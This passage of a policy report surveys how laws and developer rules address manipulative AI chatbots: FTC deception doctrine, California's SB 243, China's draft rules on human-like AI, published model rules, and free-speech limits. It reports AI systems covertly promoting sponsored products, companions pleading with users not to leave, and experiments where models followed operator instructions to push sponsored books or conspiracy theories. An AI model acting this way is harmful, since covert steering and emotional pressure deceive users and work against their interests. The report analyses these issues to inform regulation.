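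Hidden sponsorship fits the deception test well. FTC staff wrote in May 2023 that people should know when an AI product steers them towards a product or service because of a commercial relationship. The pleading companion is a harder case. The FTC could argue that a chatbot's claim to be hurt is false, but it might instead have to prove unfairness, and the company would reply that users can avoid the injury by closing the app. Section 5 does not cover political persuasion as such, but advertising a slanted chatbot as neutral might be deceptive.

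The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first breach of Section 5. In the Amazon case it could also rely on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, which covers online subscriptions and allows civil penalties. That law might help someone tricked into a chatbot subscription, but it would not help someone steered towards a bad mortgage.

In September 2025 the FTC opened an inquiry into companion chatbots. It ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they make money from users' engagement, how they develop characters, what they do with users' conversations and how they test for harm to children. The FTC issued the orders under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The orders can still reveal whether a company measures success by the length of a conversation, along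 with other facts that benchmarks don't capture.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, regulates companion chatbots. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might think it was human. They must have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and publish details of it. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and must take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. People injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

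SB 243 does not forbid AI companions from making users feel guilty about leaving. An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps against unpredictable rewards that encourage heavier use, but legislators removed that requirement. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, takes a similar approach. It requires operators to have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human.

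An older California law forbids using a bot that hides its artificial identity to sell something or influence a vote. An operator can comply by telling users that they are talking to a bot. Under all three laws, users learn about the machine but not whose interests it serves, which the persuasion experiments suggest is more useful to know.

### China's draft rules on human-like AI

In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft measures on human-like interactive AI, meaning services that imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally. The draft barred providers from designing these services to replace users' social contacts, control their psychology or induce dependence. It also barred using "emotional traps" to push people into unreasonable decisions.

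Companion services had to offer an easy exit and could not obstruct users who asked to leave. They also had to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. A companion that pleaded with users to stay would probably breach the exit rule, and no one would have to measure the harm it did to establish the breach.

The draft offered much less protection against political steering. China's existing rules on generative AI, described earlier, require a political slant. A private operator with a different political aim would break the rules mainly because of what its chatbot said, rather than because it steered users.

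### What developers promise

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published rules relevant to manipulation. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution describe how each company wants its models to behave, and both companies use these documents in training. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is about when a model becomes capable enough to be dangerous.

| Document | What it forbids or restricts | Effect on businesses building on the model | What outsiders can check |
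|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Steering users towards the model's own agenda, including through manipulation, concealed facts or selective emphasis | They can change some defaults; separate usage policies forbid manipulation and political campaigning | The published text and the model's replies to test prompts |
| Anthropic's constitution (January 2026) | Persuasion that exploits psychological weaknesses or biases | They can restrict Claude's help but may not turn it against its users | The same |
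| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Nothing outright; a model with severe manipulative capabilities triggers assessment and safeguards | None directly, since it governs Google's own decisions | The published threshold and whatever test results Google releases |

It is unclear whether the Model Spec's phrase about an agenda of the model's own covers Dark AI, where the agenda is the operator's. Other parts of the document help to answer this. The Model Spec rules out using models for manipulation that undermines people's autonomy, and says a model should not pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal in itself. Since October 2025 it has also discouraged replies that could foster isolation or emotional reliance on the model.

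Anthropic's constitution says that Claude should not manipulate users against their interests, for example through false urgency or by exploiting their emotions, even if a business instructs it to. It also says that if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. The investing chatbot with its secret fee would fail that test even if all its arguments were sound. The constitution covers Anthropic's mainline public models, but not every specialised one.

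Google DeepMind's threshold is much higher. It covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, causing harm on a severe scale. A chatbot that favours one brand of headphones would fall far below it. OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from the list of dangerous capabilities tracked under its safety framework in April 2025, and said it would handle the risk through its Model Spec and usage policies.

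A model may not follow published rules when an operator instructs it otherwise. In the e-book experiment, leading models covertly promoted sponsored books when told to, and in the experiments by Costello and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 argued for conspiracy theories. The researchers acted as the operator in both cases, a situation the rules are supposed to cover.

Developers can suspend a business that breaks their usage policies, but only if they notice the violation. Outsiders can test a model with their own prompts, but cannot see the instructions that a business has added. A developer can also change its rules at any time. Publishing the rules still has some legal value in the United States, where the FTC could treat a promise as deceptive if the company knowingly breaks it.

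### Harm or process

Whether manipulation breaches Article 5 depends on its result, and some legal scholars think this is a mistake. *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence* (Cohen, 2023), a critique of the draft AI Act, argues that manipulation wrongs people whatever its outcome, because it deprives them of the chance to reflect on someone else's objective and pursue their own. On this view, the user whom the chatbot steered into a decent fund because of a hidden fee has been wronged even if the fund does well. A law that regulated the process of manipulation could cover the hidden fee even if the user had lost no money.

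The objection to a process-based ban is that it needs a workable test of manipulation. Automated detectors are unreliable, and human readers often disagree about subtle tactics. A broad ban might also prohibit useful products, such as an app that uses peer pressure and emotional appeals to help people stop smoking.

Cohen answers the second point by following the philosopher Radim Bělohrad, who holds that concealing the intent to influence is what makes an appeal manipulative, even when its content is in plain view. Users of the smoking app know that it is trying to change their behaviour, and they share its goal. This test also makes the first point less serious for deliberate steering, because an investigator can look for an undisclosed payment or instruction instead of judging the tone of each reply. It helps less with a tactic that emerged in training, because there may be no intent to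 find.

A harm threshold makes sense for a ban that carries fines of up to 7% of turnover. Lawmakers could keep the threshold for that ban and set smaller penalties for hidden steering that does no measurable damage. Together, the AI Act and consumer law already work roughly this way.

### Disclosure or prohibition

Disclosure is attractive because it leaves the choice with users. Some people may be happy to get free advice from a chatbot that earns commission, just as they accept advertisements in a free newspaper. A ban would take away that option.

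Critics reply that disclosure leaves users to protect themselves. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, makes this complaint about the Digital Fairness Act, even though the Act contains new prohibitions. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, trace manipulative design to business models that depend on engagement. Labels do not remove the incentive those business models create. The critics also have some support from the experiments described earlier, in which "Sponsored" labels and general warnings had weak effects.

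However, DISARM's warnings, which named the chatbot's hidden goal, were much more effective. The mortgage borrower would learn far more from "This lender pays us, and its loan has an exit charge" than from "Sponsored". A rule could require that kind of disclosure for ordinary commissions and ban designs that offer users little even when disclosed, such as making it hard to leave a conversation. But an operator willing to hide its purpose may also lie on the label, so both the requirement and the ban depend on inspectors who can examine the system.

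### Free speech

A law against steering could also restrict speech. This matters most in the United States, where the First Amendment protects even one-sided and badly argued political opinions. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court wrote that a platform's selection and arrangement of other people's posts can be expressive activity. An operator could argue that giving a chatbot a political slant is no different from editing a partisan newspaper. A government with the power to punish "manipulative" answers could also use it against answers it dislikes.

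Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over the death of a teenager who had used Character.AI, declined to rule at that early stage of the case that it was. This is a weak basis for regulation, because a higher court could decide otherwise and users have their own interest in receiving what a chatbot writes.

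Commercial steering is easier to regulate than political steering. The First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech, so a rule against hidden commissions would have a strong legal basis. For political steering, lawmakers could require disclosure without restricting the opinions themselves. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld disclosure rules for political advertising even as it struck down limits on corporate political spending. A rule requiring operators to disclose any instruction to favour a party would apply equally to left and right, and a company could still run a partisan chatbot as long as its users knew. Operators might still challenge the rule as compelled speech, particularly if it required them to describe a general outlook instead of a specific instruction or payment.
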